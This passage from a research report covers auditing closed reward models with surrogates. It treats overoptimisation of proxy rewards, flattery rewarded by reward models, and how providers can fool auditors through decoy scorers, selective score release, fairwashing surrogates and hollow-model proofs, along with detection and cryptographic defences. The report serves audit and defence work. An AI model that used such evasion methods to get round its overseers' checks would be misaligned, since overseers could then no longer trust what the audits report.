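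| Questions included | r² for predictions | r² for sentence effects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "True" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "False" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap almost disappears when the correct answer is held fixed, and it reverses for questions that both models get right. Part of the reversal comes from the selection, since dropping the wrong answers narrows the range of log-odds. The high figure in the first row therefore comes largely from easy cases. Easy cases can also raise the overall agreement between a scorer and its copy.

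The study also found that Qwen 2.5 14B, the best open stand-in for GPT-4o, gave more reliable explanations when one sentence in the passage supported the answer especially strongly. On these questions, a third of the total, Qwen identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time. Guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question 63%. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its own answer did not indicate which explanations to trust.

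The open models' attention patterns also predicted almost nothing about which sentences changed another model's answer, even though the models attended to much the same words (median r² of 0.90).

Chlenski and colleagues tested classification, not reward scoring, and their surrogates had not been trained to imitate the targets. A surrogate trained on a closed model's scores might match it better on which parts of an answer affect the score. An auditor can check this with the same test, which needs only scores from the closed model. The auditor deletes a sentence from an answer, scores both versions with both models, and compares how much each model's score changes.

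### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models explain their choices, so auditors can compare reasons more directly. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) describes a user who froze during a presentation. The reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the sympathetic answer has bullet points.

The table compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on three sets of preference pairs. Its last two columns show how often a correct choice came with an unsound reason.

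| Test set | Correct choices, Qwen3-14B | Correct choices, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The researchers trained a smaller Qwen model against each of two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, a difference nobody could have predicted from the reward models' accuracy figures.

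The unsound reasons are a plausible cause, but this comparison doesn't establish that. It involves only two reward models, and Qwen3-14B comes from the same family as the policy, which Malik and colleagues found can affect the outcome. The measure of soundness is also imperfect. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged the others against them, and when Lai and colleagues also tested Gemini itself, it had the lowest rate of unsound reasons. A model's written explanation may also differ from what produced its choice.

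### What an overall figure hides

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the original on 84% of 10,000 pairs, of which 200 concern medical advice. The surrogate could be wrong about all 200 and still reach 84% by agreeing on about 86% of the other pairs, so the overall figure would not reveal the problem. An auditor who used the surrogate to check whether the company rewards caution about medicines would get the opposite of the right answer.

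Breaking the results down by topic can show where the surrogate disagrees with the reward model, if there are enough pairs on each topic. A random test set of 500 pairs would contain about ten on medical advice. Disagreement on all ten would be obvious, but a milder problem could be missed. If the surrogate agreed on six of the ten, its true agreement rate on the topic could plausibly be anywhere between 31% and 83%. If it agreed on 120 out of 200, the range would narrow to between 53% and 67%. An auditor therefore needs extra pairs for each important topic.

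Differences between a copy and its original tend to cluster. When Hasan trained a small Qwen model on a larger one's answers, the average similarity in meaning between their answers rose from 0.79 to 0.86. A language model asked to pick the larger model's answer from a pair beat guessing by 15.8 percentage points before training and 8.1 after. The remaining differences were most visible in style and format, in technical questions, and in questions whose wording Hasan had altered. The models were chatbots rather than reward models, but style and format are among the things an auditor of a reward model wants to test.

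Results by topic can also predict what happens in training better than general scores do. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tested this by training the same starting policy separately with each of 17 reward models. It reports that scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than a tenth of the variation in the policies' results, while scores on a cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%.

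### Preferences from the underlying model

Developers and auditors usually build a reward model on an existing language model, which already favours some words over others. Christian and colleagues tested how much of this bias survives training. They trained reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data and settings, then had each model score words as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever.

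The Llama-based reward model favoured achievement words and the Gemma-based one favoured relationship words, as with the public reward models. With a dataset of 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed the same.

Training on more data reduced the differences between model families, but slowly. Christian and colleagues trained further models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, and estimate that overcoming the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 pairs or more. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another research group differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though that group's training method deliberately preserves some of the underlying model's abilities and may also preserve its preferences.

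These experiments covered only small models and two kinds of words, so 100,000 preference pairs can't be taken as a general threshold. But JudgeStealer's copies learned from only 600 scores. Even if a score carries much more information than a preference pair, a surrogate trained on so few scores will probably keep many of the preferences of the model it was built on, particularly on subjects the scores don't cover.

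Ideally, an auditor would build the surrogate on the same language model as the closed reward model. That language model is likely to be private, so the auditor can instead train several surrogates on the same scores, each built on a different model family, such as Llama, Gemma or Qwen. If only the Llama-based surrogate favours a certain kind of answer, the preference probably came from Llama.

When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by similarity. They reason that a large group is more likely to be right because several methods arrived at the same result. However, Christian and colleagues' findings imply that five Llama-based surrogates may agree because they share Llama's preferences. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three surrogates from three model families. Even those three could share a bias if their developers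 used similar training text.

An auditor can also look at how each surrogate changes during training. In Christian and colleagues' experiment, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for achievement words such as "choice", while the Llama-based model did so for relationship words such as "families". These changes came from the preference data, whereas the final rankings also reflected the starting model. If a preference was just as strong before the surrogate was trained on any scores, it is poor evidence about the original.

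### Errors under optimisation

An auditor may search for the answers a surrogate scores highest, or train a policy on the surrogate to predict what training on the company's reward would produce. Both methods select answers that the surrogate scores highly, and some of those scores are mistakes.

Suppose the surrogate wrongly gives a very high score to 1% of answers. A single answer picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of them. Among 100 independent candidates, the chance that there is at least one is

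1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

and because its score is very high, the surrogate will probably choose it. Mistakes in the other direction do much less damage, since losing one good candidate out of 100 hardly matters.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a classic OpenAI study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the large model's scores. They were studying how developers' reward models fail, but their results also bear on auditing, because an auditor's surrogate is likewise a small model trained on a large one's choices.

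They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the small model picks one. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the baseline. The large model's average score then changed by

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n sampling
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning

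where α and β depend on the small model and the method. At first α dominates and the true score rises. Later β takes over and the true score falls, even though the small model's own scores keep going up.

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, picking the best of 10 answers gains 0.83. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 147 answers and falls to 0.75 with 22,000. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

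Making the small models larger and training them on more data each delayed the decline in the true score. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach either the gain or the decline, so an auditor can't apply one method's safe limit to the other. Adding a drift penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given divergence, and in this setup it worked much like stopping early.

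Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, now supply one. Their theory puts a ceiling on the true gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true scores among the answers, K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons used for training, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With 300,000 comparisons and p set to 0.1% for illustration, the second term is 6.4. Best-of-n sampling reaches that divergence at about 1,600 answers, and sampling more answers can't raise the limit.

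To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used an Nvidia reward model with 70 billion parameters as the original and trained Qwen models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to copy its choices in M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest true score each copy could achieve grew roughly with the square root of log M. If it were exactly proportional, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the peak by only 40%. The data don't determine the exact formula, because log M without the square root fitted the smallest copies about equally well. But growth in proportion to M, or to its square root, fitted much worse in every test.

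They also located each peak from the original's scores. An auditor would have to do the same, because the surrogate's own scores don't show when they have stopped being reliable.

A reward model that is highly accurate on a test set can still lead to a bad policy when used for training. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a low enough expected error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions for which the trained policy can still do badly, even with penalties for drift like those used in RLHF. The main cause is that training moves the policy towards answers that were rare in the test data.

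*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that certain wrong rankings don't hurt training and may even help it. Accuracy measures that account for this usually predict a policy's results better than plain accuracy does, though the relationship can still be weak. An auditor who wants to claim that a surrogate would train the same behaviour therefore has to test that claim separately. Best-of-n sampling is an easy first test, because the original reward model only has to score the surrogate's picks. More testing is needed after that, because a benchmark can predict best-of-n results well, as Malik and colleagues' does, and still fail to predict the results of RLHF.

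### The distance between two rewards

Training policies takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to compare two rewards directly. Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between 0 and 1 that ignores differences that can't affect the best policy.

EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form. For agents that earn rewards step by step, this removes potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of situations, and converts it into a distance:

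distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Doubling every score or adding a constant leaves the correlation unchanged, so neither affects the distance. For scores of complete answers, an auditor can apply the same idea more simply by subtracting each prompt's average score before calculating the correlation. Correlations of 1, 0.98 and 0.5 give distances of 0, 0.1 and 0.5.

EPIC obeys the triangle inequality: the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. An auditor can therefore query the closed model once, build a surrogate, and use the surrogate for all later comparisons. Suppose the surrogate is at a distance of 0.1 from the closed model, and a reward fitted to experts' choices is at a distance of 0.4 from the surrogate. Then the distance between the closed model and the experts' reward must be between 0.3 and 0.5, which corresponds to a correlation between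 0.82 and 0.50. So even a surrogate that has a correlation of 0.98 with the closed model leaves a lot of uncertainty about how closely the company's reward follows expert opinion.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that if two rewards are close, the best policy for one loses little when judged by the other. The limit they prove on this loss grows with the distance between the rewards and with a factor for coverage. If one test answer in 1,000 opens with a compliment and the trained policy opens one answer in 20 that way, the factor is at least 50, and the limit is at least 50 times as high as it would be with a factor of 1. An auditor should therefore measure the distance on answers like those a trained policy would write.

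Later work found further weaknesses in EPIC. *STARC* (2023) points out that EPIC's guarantee compares the loss with the overall size of the reward, when the relevant comparison is with how much a policy could have gained. A loss that looks small by EPIC's measure may be nearly all of the possible gain. STARC's distances avoid this problem and also give a lower bound on the worst-case loss. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), EPIC's conversion to standard form also evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

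All these distances are averages over a set of situations, so a surrogate with a small distance, like one with high overall agreement, can still have a large error on a rare topic.

### What random samples can't guarantee

The usual way to check a surrogate is to compare it with the original on randomly chosen answers. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, show that this comparison proves little about the answers a search will select. They study surrogates for expensive experiments, such as models that predict how well a design will perform, but their theorems apply to any surrogate used to pick the highest-scoring candidate.

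They prove that a surrogate can have an r² as close to 1 as you like and still pick the worst candidate. A low error rate in a random sample doesn't guarantee a good choice either. If the surrogate overrates a share p of candidates and then chooses from N of them, the chance that it picks an overrated one can be as high as 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1% and N at 100, that maximum is 63%, as in the earlier example.

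To guarantee by random sampling that at most 1% of selections from 100 candidates are overrated, an auditor would have to show that the surrogate overrates no more than one answer in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 random answers, none of them overrated.

Ma and Zhao propose checking the surrogate's selections instead. The auditor draws 100 candidates, lets the surrogate choose one, and has the original evaluate only that one. About 300 rounds without a failure give the same guarantee. A single score from a reward model means little, so the auditor should also have the original score a reference answer to the same prompt, which brings the total to about 600 queries. At one query per second, this takes ten minutes, while the random sample would take more than eight hours even without reference answers.

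The test that needs few queries shows that the selected answers deserve their high scores, but not that the surrogate found the best candidates. Ma and Zhao prove that, in the worst case, no test can guarantee this with far fewer than N/ρ queries, where N is the number of candidates and ρ is the permitted failure rate. For 100 candidates and a failure rate of 1%, that is on the order of 10,000 queries. An auditor can therefore confirm with few queries that the original model rewards something the surrogate found, but needs far more to establish that the surrogate missed nothing.

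The candidates in their experiments were settings for machine-learning programs and designs for neural networks, all with known true values. Two surrogates built the same way overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When each was used to choose from 1,000 candidates, the first never led to an overrated pick and the second always did. Across 432 surrogates, the rank correlation between r² and the quality of the selections was as low as 0.33 in one condition. A related test of the surrogate's selections, with 120 rounds, gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Nobody has yet repeated these experiments with reward models, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

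A passing result applies only to the surrogate tested and the kind of candidates it chose from. Ma and Zhao treat the result as expired when someone retrains the surrogate or conditions change. In their experiments, retesting required no more resources than the first test. An auditor should therefore repeat the test whenever a company updates its reward model.

### A reporting standard

These results suggest what an auditor should publish with any finding from a surrogate. The table uses an invented audit, which found that opening an answer with a compliment raises its score.

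| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The original's version and the date of the queries | Version of 1 March, queried from 3 to 5 March |
| Agreement on held-out pairs, overall and on the topic of the finding | 84% of 2,000 pairs overall; 71% of 200 pairs that differ in flattery |
| The same model's agreement before it learned from the scores | 78% overall; 62% on flattery |
| Results from surrogates built on different model families | Compliment adds 0.5 (Llama), 0.4 (Gemma) and 0.1 (Qwen) |
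| Uncertainty | Agreement on flattery between 64% and 77% |
| A direct check on the original | Compliment adds 0.30 in 200 matched pairs, with a range of 0.16 to 0.44 |

The held-out pairs should come from prompts that were not in the surrogate's training data. To estimate uncertainty, the auditor can recalculate each result on many random resamples of the prompts, as Chlenski and colleagues did with 1,000. Resampling individual pairs would make the results look too certain if several pairs share a prompt. The auditor should publish the results of every surrogate, including the Qwen-based one whose scores barely changed with the compliment, so that readers can see that the size of the effect depends on the underlying model.

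Checking a finding directly on the original model matters most. In the example, this takes 400 queries, two for each matched pair, and replaces three conflicting estimates with a measurement of the original. Each finding needs its own check, because a surrogate that is right about compliments may be wrong about refusals. The check should also match the claim. If the auditor claims that the reward would make a chatbot more flattering, matched pairs aren't enough, and the original should also score answers from a policy trained on the surrogate. An auditor who has only released scores can test a finding on scored pairs kept out of training, if enough of them differ in the relevant way. Otherwise, the auditor should publish the finding as a prediction about the closed model.

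## How companies can limit or mislead an outside audit

All the checks so far assume that the scores come from the reward model used to train the chatbot, and that the auditor may collect them and train a surrogate on them. The company decides which model produces the scores and whether the auditor may use them this way. If the scores come from a different model, better statistics can only make the audit more precise about that model.

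### Selective release, silent changes and decoys

A company can mislead an auditor by releasing only some of its scores, without changing any of them. Suppose flattering answers beat candid ones in 6,000 of 10,000 scored pairs. If the company deletes 2,000 of those wins before releasing the rest, the remaining 8,000 pairs split evenly, which hides the preference for flattery. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies ways to manipulate an audit dataset so that it appears to meet a fairness standard, and statistical tests for detecting this. An auditor who chooses which answers to score, or draws a random sample from a complete log, is much harder to fool.

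The scorer can also change during an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

A company can go further and alter what auditors see in order to mislead them. The same paper recounts a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam adverts that turned up. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators and let Meta avoid the cost of checking its advertisers.

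Some mismatches aren't meant to mislead. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) points to the layers between a model and its users, such as routing, retrieval and personalisation. Outsiders can't change these layers one at a time, so they can't tell which one caused a difference.

### How few answers a company has to change

Godinot and colleagues calculate how many answers a company must falsify to pass a test of equal treatment. Let d be the true gap between two groups' approval rates, ε the largest gap the auditor allows, and n the size of the smaller group in the test. The company has to change at least

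(d − ε) × n

answers, rounded up. In a test with 200 people in each group, hiding an excess of one percentage point takes only two false answers.

An auditor can include k questions whose correct answers they already know, for instance from the company's public service. If the company can't recognise these questions and gives m false answers out of N, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − m/N)^k. With 20 known answers and two false ones among 400, that chance is only about 10%.

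Scores for matched pairs are especially easy to manipulate because the pairs reveal what the auditor is testing. If an opening compliment adds 0.3 to a score, the company's software only has to recognise such compliments and subtract 0.3 from the scores it sends to auditors to hide the effect.

Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding the real test in a larger one. The auditor sends a large set of candidate questions, and the company answers them all and sends back a digest, a short summary computed from the answers. The auditor then retrieves the answers to a chosen subset through encrypted requests that hide the choice from the company. To be confident of passing, the company now has to falsify many more answers, which raises its chance of being caught. To use this method to test a reward model for flattery, an auditor should mix pairs that differ by a compliment with pairs that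 differ in many other ways. Otherwise the company could work out the subject of the audit from the candidate questions.

### What the theory rules out

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask whether an audit can stay valid after the auditor leaves. They assume the company may switch to another model as long as the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. An audit is manipulation-proof if every model the company could switch to would give nearly the same audit result.

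Even if a random sample measures a model accurately, the company can later change the model's overall behavior without changing any of the answers the auditor saw. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 of 2,000 loan applicants and finds that the model approves half of them. The company could then switch to a model that makes the same decisions for those 1,000 but rejects everyone else, which would cut the overall approval rate to 25%, or one that approves everyone else, which would raise it to 75%.

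Auditors can do better if they know the company uses a simple kind of model. If the model draws a straight line between approvals and rejections, for example, a few well-chosen questions can leave the company little room to change it. Large neural networks are too flexible for this to work. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a model can fit any set of answers, no strategy for choosing questions gives a better guarantee than random sampling. The proof covers yes-or-no decisions, but reward models are also large networks, so well-chosen questions are unlikely to solve the problem for them.

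Checking a company's answers against correctly labelled cases can help an auditor detect manipulation, if the cases are private. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers an auditor who becomes suspicious when the answers fit such cases badly. If the company knows the cases, it can always construct answers that look both fair and honest. Companies can also get public preference datasets such as HelpSteer2, so an auditor should collect new expert judgments and keep them private.

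A second way to observe the company's system is better still. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, since revised) that an auditor who sees only the company's audit interface can't detect a decoy that meets the standard, however many queries the auditor sends. They cite the 2024 European elections, when researchers compared TikTok's official data service with its public interface and found that the two didn't match.

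The second source may be imperfect. In a test on census data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues matched the two sources by guessing people's gender from their names, which was right 94.2% of the time. An honest company would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, so the auditor suspects manipulation only if there are clearly more. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, the method caught manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor must estimate the normal mismatch rate independently, because a company that supplied the estimate could overstate it to hide its manipulation among the expected errors.

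Auditors can check a private reward model against the chatbot it was used to train. If the reward model they are shown penalises flattery but the chatbot flatters far more than its baseline, the company should explain the mismatch. The explanation may be honest, since another reward signal used in training could have encouraged flattery, as OpenAI's thumbs-up signal may have done in 2025.

### Fairwashing

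Companies can also mislead people with an explanation. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. A company can do this by publishing a readable surrogate that imitates the model closely but behaves better.

Their software, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that make this quantity as small as possible:

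(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Raising β gives more weight in the search to looking fair and less to being faithful to the model. For each of two datasets, Aïvodji and colleagues generated 50 rule lists at each of 12 settings. They kept those with less than half the model's unfairness, then picked the most faithful.

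| Data | Model's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Surrogate's agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The income surrogate agrees with the original model on nine cases in ten, so it would look trustworthy by the usual standard. But a tool that ranks features by influence put gender second for the original model and last for the surrogate. The software could also tailor explanations to individuals. At the highest β, it found a rule list for each rejected woman in the income data that gave her the same decision as the model and showed no unfairness among people similar to her.

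A company could do the same with a rubric. It could publish one that never mentions agreeing with the user, chosen from many that match its reward model on about 76% of pairs. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this with ARGO, whose published rubrics described some unflattering habits.

Testing on new cases may not expose a misleading surrogate. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such surrogates can also justify later decisions that weren't used to build them. They propose calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates with high fidelity. If surrogates that agree with the model 90% of the time can have an unfairness gap anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, a published surrogate with a gap of 0.05 is very weak evidence about the model's own gap. Auditors with query access can more simply test the claim on the original model.

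### Detecting a swapped model

If auditors have their own copy of the genuine model, they can check whether a service is running it. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical comparison of two sets of answers. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a version that uses ordinary questions and asks each only once, so the provider has no unusual pattern to notice. It works like this:

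1. The auditor sends a question to the service and gets one answer.
2. The auditor's own copy answers the same question 100 times.
3. The copy rates how surprising each of the 101 answers is. For every token in an answer, it finds the token's place in its own ranking of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm and averages the results.
4. The software calculates what share of the copy's answers have a lower rating than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
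5. After 100 questions, it tests whether these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so about 10 of the 100 shares should be above 0.9. If 40 are, the service is probably running something else. The test measures the overall unevenness with

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

where n is the number of questions and rᵢ is the i-th smallest share. The auditor rejects the claim that the models match if a value this large would occur less than 5% of the time by chance.

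Zhu and colleagues measured how often the test caught a swap, averaged over every proportion of swapped answers from none to all. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, 0.39 to 0.64 for models compressed to 4-bit numbers, and 0.05 to 0.13 for milder 8-bit compression, so the test usually missed small changes. On real services, the test flagged Llama 3.2 3B at two hosting companies in more than 96% of trials. Zhu and colleagues did not try the test against a provider who knew how it worked.

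The test requires a genuine copy of the model for comparison, so it suits open models but not closed scorers. It could check whether a host is running DeepSeek's released weights, for example, though a failure might come from a system prompt rather than different weights. For a closed scorer, a surrogate can't replace the genuine copy, because it differs from the original even when the company is honest. Auditors can still resubmit old answers among new ones and check whether the scores have changed. This can reveal a change of version, but not a decoy that has been there from the start.

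### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A company can use cryptography to tie scores to one model without releasing the model. It first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights. Finding different weights with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so if the company later changes the model, the fingerprint will no longer match.

To show which model produced a score, the company needs a zero-knowledge proof as well as a fingerprint. Such a proof lets an outsider verify a calculation without seeing the private numbers in it. When the auditor submits a prompt and an answer, the company returns the score with a proof that the fingerprinted weights give exactly that score for that text. The auditor's software checks the proof against the published fingerprint and rejects it if any part doesn't match.

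*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how these proofs work. The company's software rewrites the model's calculation as a huge set of equations between whole numbers. It commits to all the intermediate results, then has to answer random challenges about them. A language model's work is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which means computing long sums. A method called sumcheck checks a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round, a false claim has only a tiny chance of surviving the challenge. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the software uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the proof shows that every value the model used for them is in the table.

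These proofs have become much faster to produce. An early system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a newer system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve.

| System | Model | Seconds per token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 0.023 | No |
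| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.009 | Yes |

The hardware differs, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Sable's proofs cost 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens at public prices. A proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports 71 to 93 times for FlashProve.

That would be far too expensive for every ChatGPT conversation, but an audit needs only a few hundred scores. Conventional reward models are also convenient because they read a text once and don't have to generate anything. The previous section's test of a surrogate's selections took 600 queries. At Sable's cost and speed, proving the scores for 600 texts of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $38 and take 15 hours on one graphics processor. At FlashProve's speed, 600 texts of 1,024 tokens would take about an hour and a half. Nobody has published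 such an audit of a reward model, but the cost and time should be similar because a conventional reward model differs from a language model only in its last layer.

Sable's proofs reveal some information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. That limit allows a targeted audit but not scoring all 256,000 tokens in a Gemma vocabulary.

Proofs of this kind also require a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. If the company trained its chatbot on scores from the original, the auditor would be examining a similar model rather than the one that produced those scores. The company should report how much the two versions' scores differ.

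Song's system avoids the whole-number version by checking random parts of the ordinary calculation, but at its default settings it would accept a result even if nearly half of the computation were wrong. The check is still strict enough to catch a company that runs a cheaper model. But a company that wants to hide a bias might change only the last layer of a reward model, a tiny part of the computation that can completely change the scores. Song says the system isn't meant to catch small tampering by a provider that has done the full computation.

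Auditors could instead rely on special chips that certify which program ran on them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes safety tests that run inside such hardware, so outsiders can confirm which model was tested. This is faster, but auditors have to trust the chip's maker. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits that must not depend on such trust, and hardware or random checks for large volumes.

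### Was it the scorer used in training?

Even a perfect proof applies only to the model the company committed to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a provider that announces a large model but fills it with weights that make many layers pass their input along unchanged. In practice the provider runs a small model, but every proof is still valid because the announced model with those weights would give the same answers. Similarly, a company could commit to a well-behaved reward model, prove every score it gives to auditors, and train its chatbot with a different one.

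A company could close this gap by proving how it trained the model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes ZkAudit, in which a company commits to its data and final weights, then proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request any calculation on the data or weights, and the company returns the result with a proof. The method reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against data that was manipulated beforehand.

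The main obstacle is computing time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls training substantially harder to prove than ordinary use. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks on one processor, and leading companies' models are far larger.

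*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes an alternative that needs less computation and checks the finished model. The company proves that its committed model performs as well as claimed on examples the auditor picks. The proof takes between 16 and 131 seconds for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Applied to a reward model, it could show that the committed model fits a set of preference pairs, but not that the company used the model to train anything.

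A spot check would be more practical. The company commits to the reward model before training starts, and during training it commits to a log of the chatbot's answers and their rewards. The auditor later picks a few hundred entries at random and asks for a proof of each score. If 5% of the logged rewards came from another scorer, a sample of 200 entries would almost certainly include at least one of them. The company could still keep a false log, so the auditor would also need some evidence that the log belongs to the real training run.

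### What the terms of service allow

An auditor may be technically able to build a surrogate without being permitted to. The table summarises the relevant restrictions from the terms that the companies published in 2024 and 2025. The companies revise these terms often, so an auditor has to check the current text.

| Company | Reverse engineering | Training on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not allowed; the business terms also name model extraction | Not allowed for competing models; the business terms make an exception for classifiers that the customer doesn't distribute |
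| Anthropic | Not allowed | Not allowed for competing models |
| Google (Gemini API) | Not allowed, including extracting or copying any part of a model | Not allowed for competing models |

A surrogate built for an audit only scores answers, so it does not obviously compete with a chatbot, and OpenAI's exception for classifiers might well cover it if the auditor keeps it private. Publishing the weights so that others could check the work would fall outside that exception, and would also let a rival use the surrogate to train a chatbot.

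The bans on reverse engineering are a bigger problem because they apply even to auditors who don't compete with the company. Working out what a company's hidden reward model favours looks very much like trying to discover a component of its system, even if the auditor uses only the chatbot's answers.

OpenAI's consumer terms also forbid automated collection of outputs. An auditor who wants 50,000 answers, as in *IR³*, must therefore use the programming interface, where the chatbot may behave differently. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) warns that researchers who use undocumented interfaces may breach a site's terms and could lose access or face legal action.

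### Action against distillation

Companies have become stricter because competitors train their own models on the companies' model outputs, a practice known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude score answers against rubrics, so that it served as a reward model for DeepSeek's training.

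An auditor who copies Claude's judgments would send the same kind of request. The scale is much smaller, since JudgeStealer needed only 600 queries, but a system that looks for repeated grading tasks could flag both. Anthropic also said that it had tightened verification for educational accounts and security research programmes, which honest academics use but fraudulent users had exploited.

A law against distillation could apply to an audit, depending on how it defines distillation. A ban on training any model on another company's outputs without permission would cover a surrogate, even one that never leaves the auditor's computer, but a ban on using outputs to build a competing product usually would not. Using fake accounts or false identities would put an auditor at risk under either ban.

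The companies have reasonable grounds for some restrictions. Training a leading model is expensive, and a rival that copies its behaviour avoids much of that cost. Anthropic argues that copied models may lack the original's safeguards. A faithful surrogate of a reward model could also help people find text that scores well without being good. Companies could address these concerns without banning small audits by identified researchers who keep their surrogates private.

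### Proposals for a safe harbour

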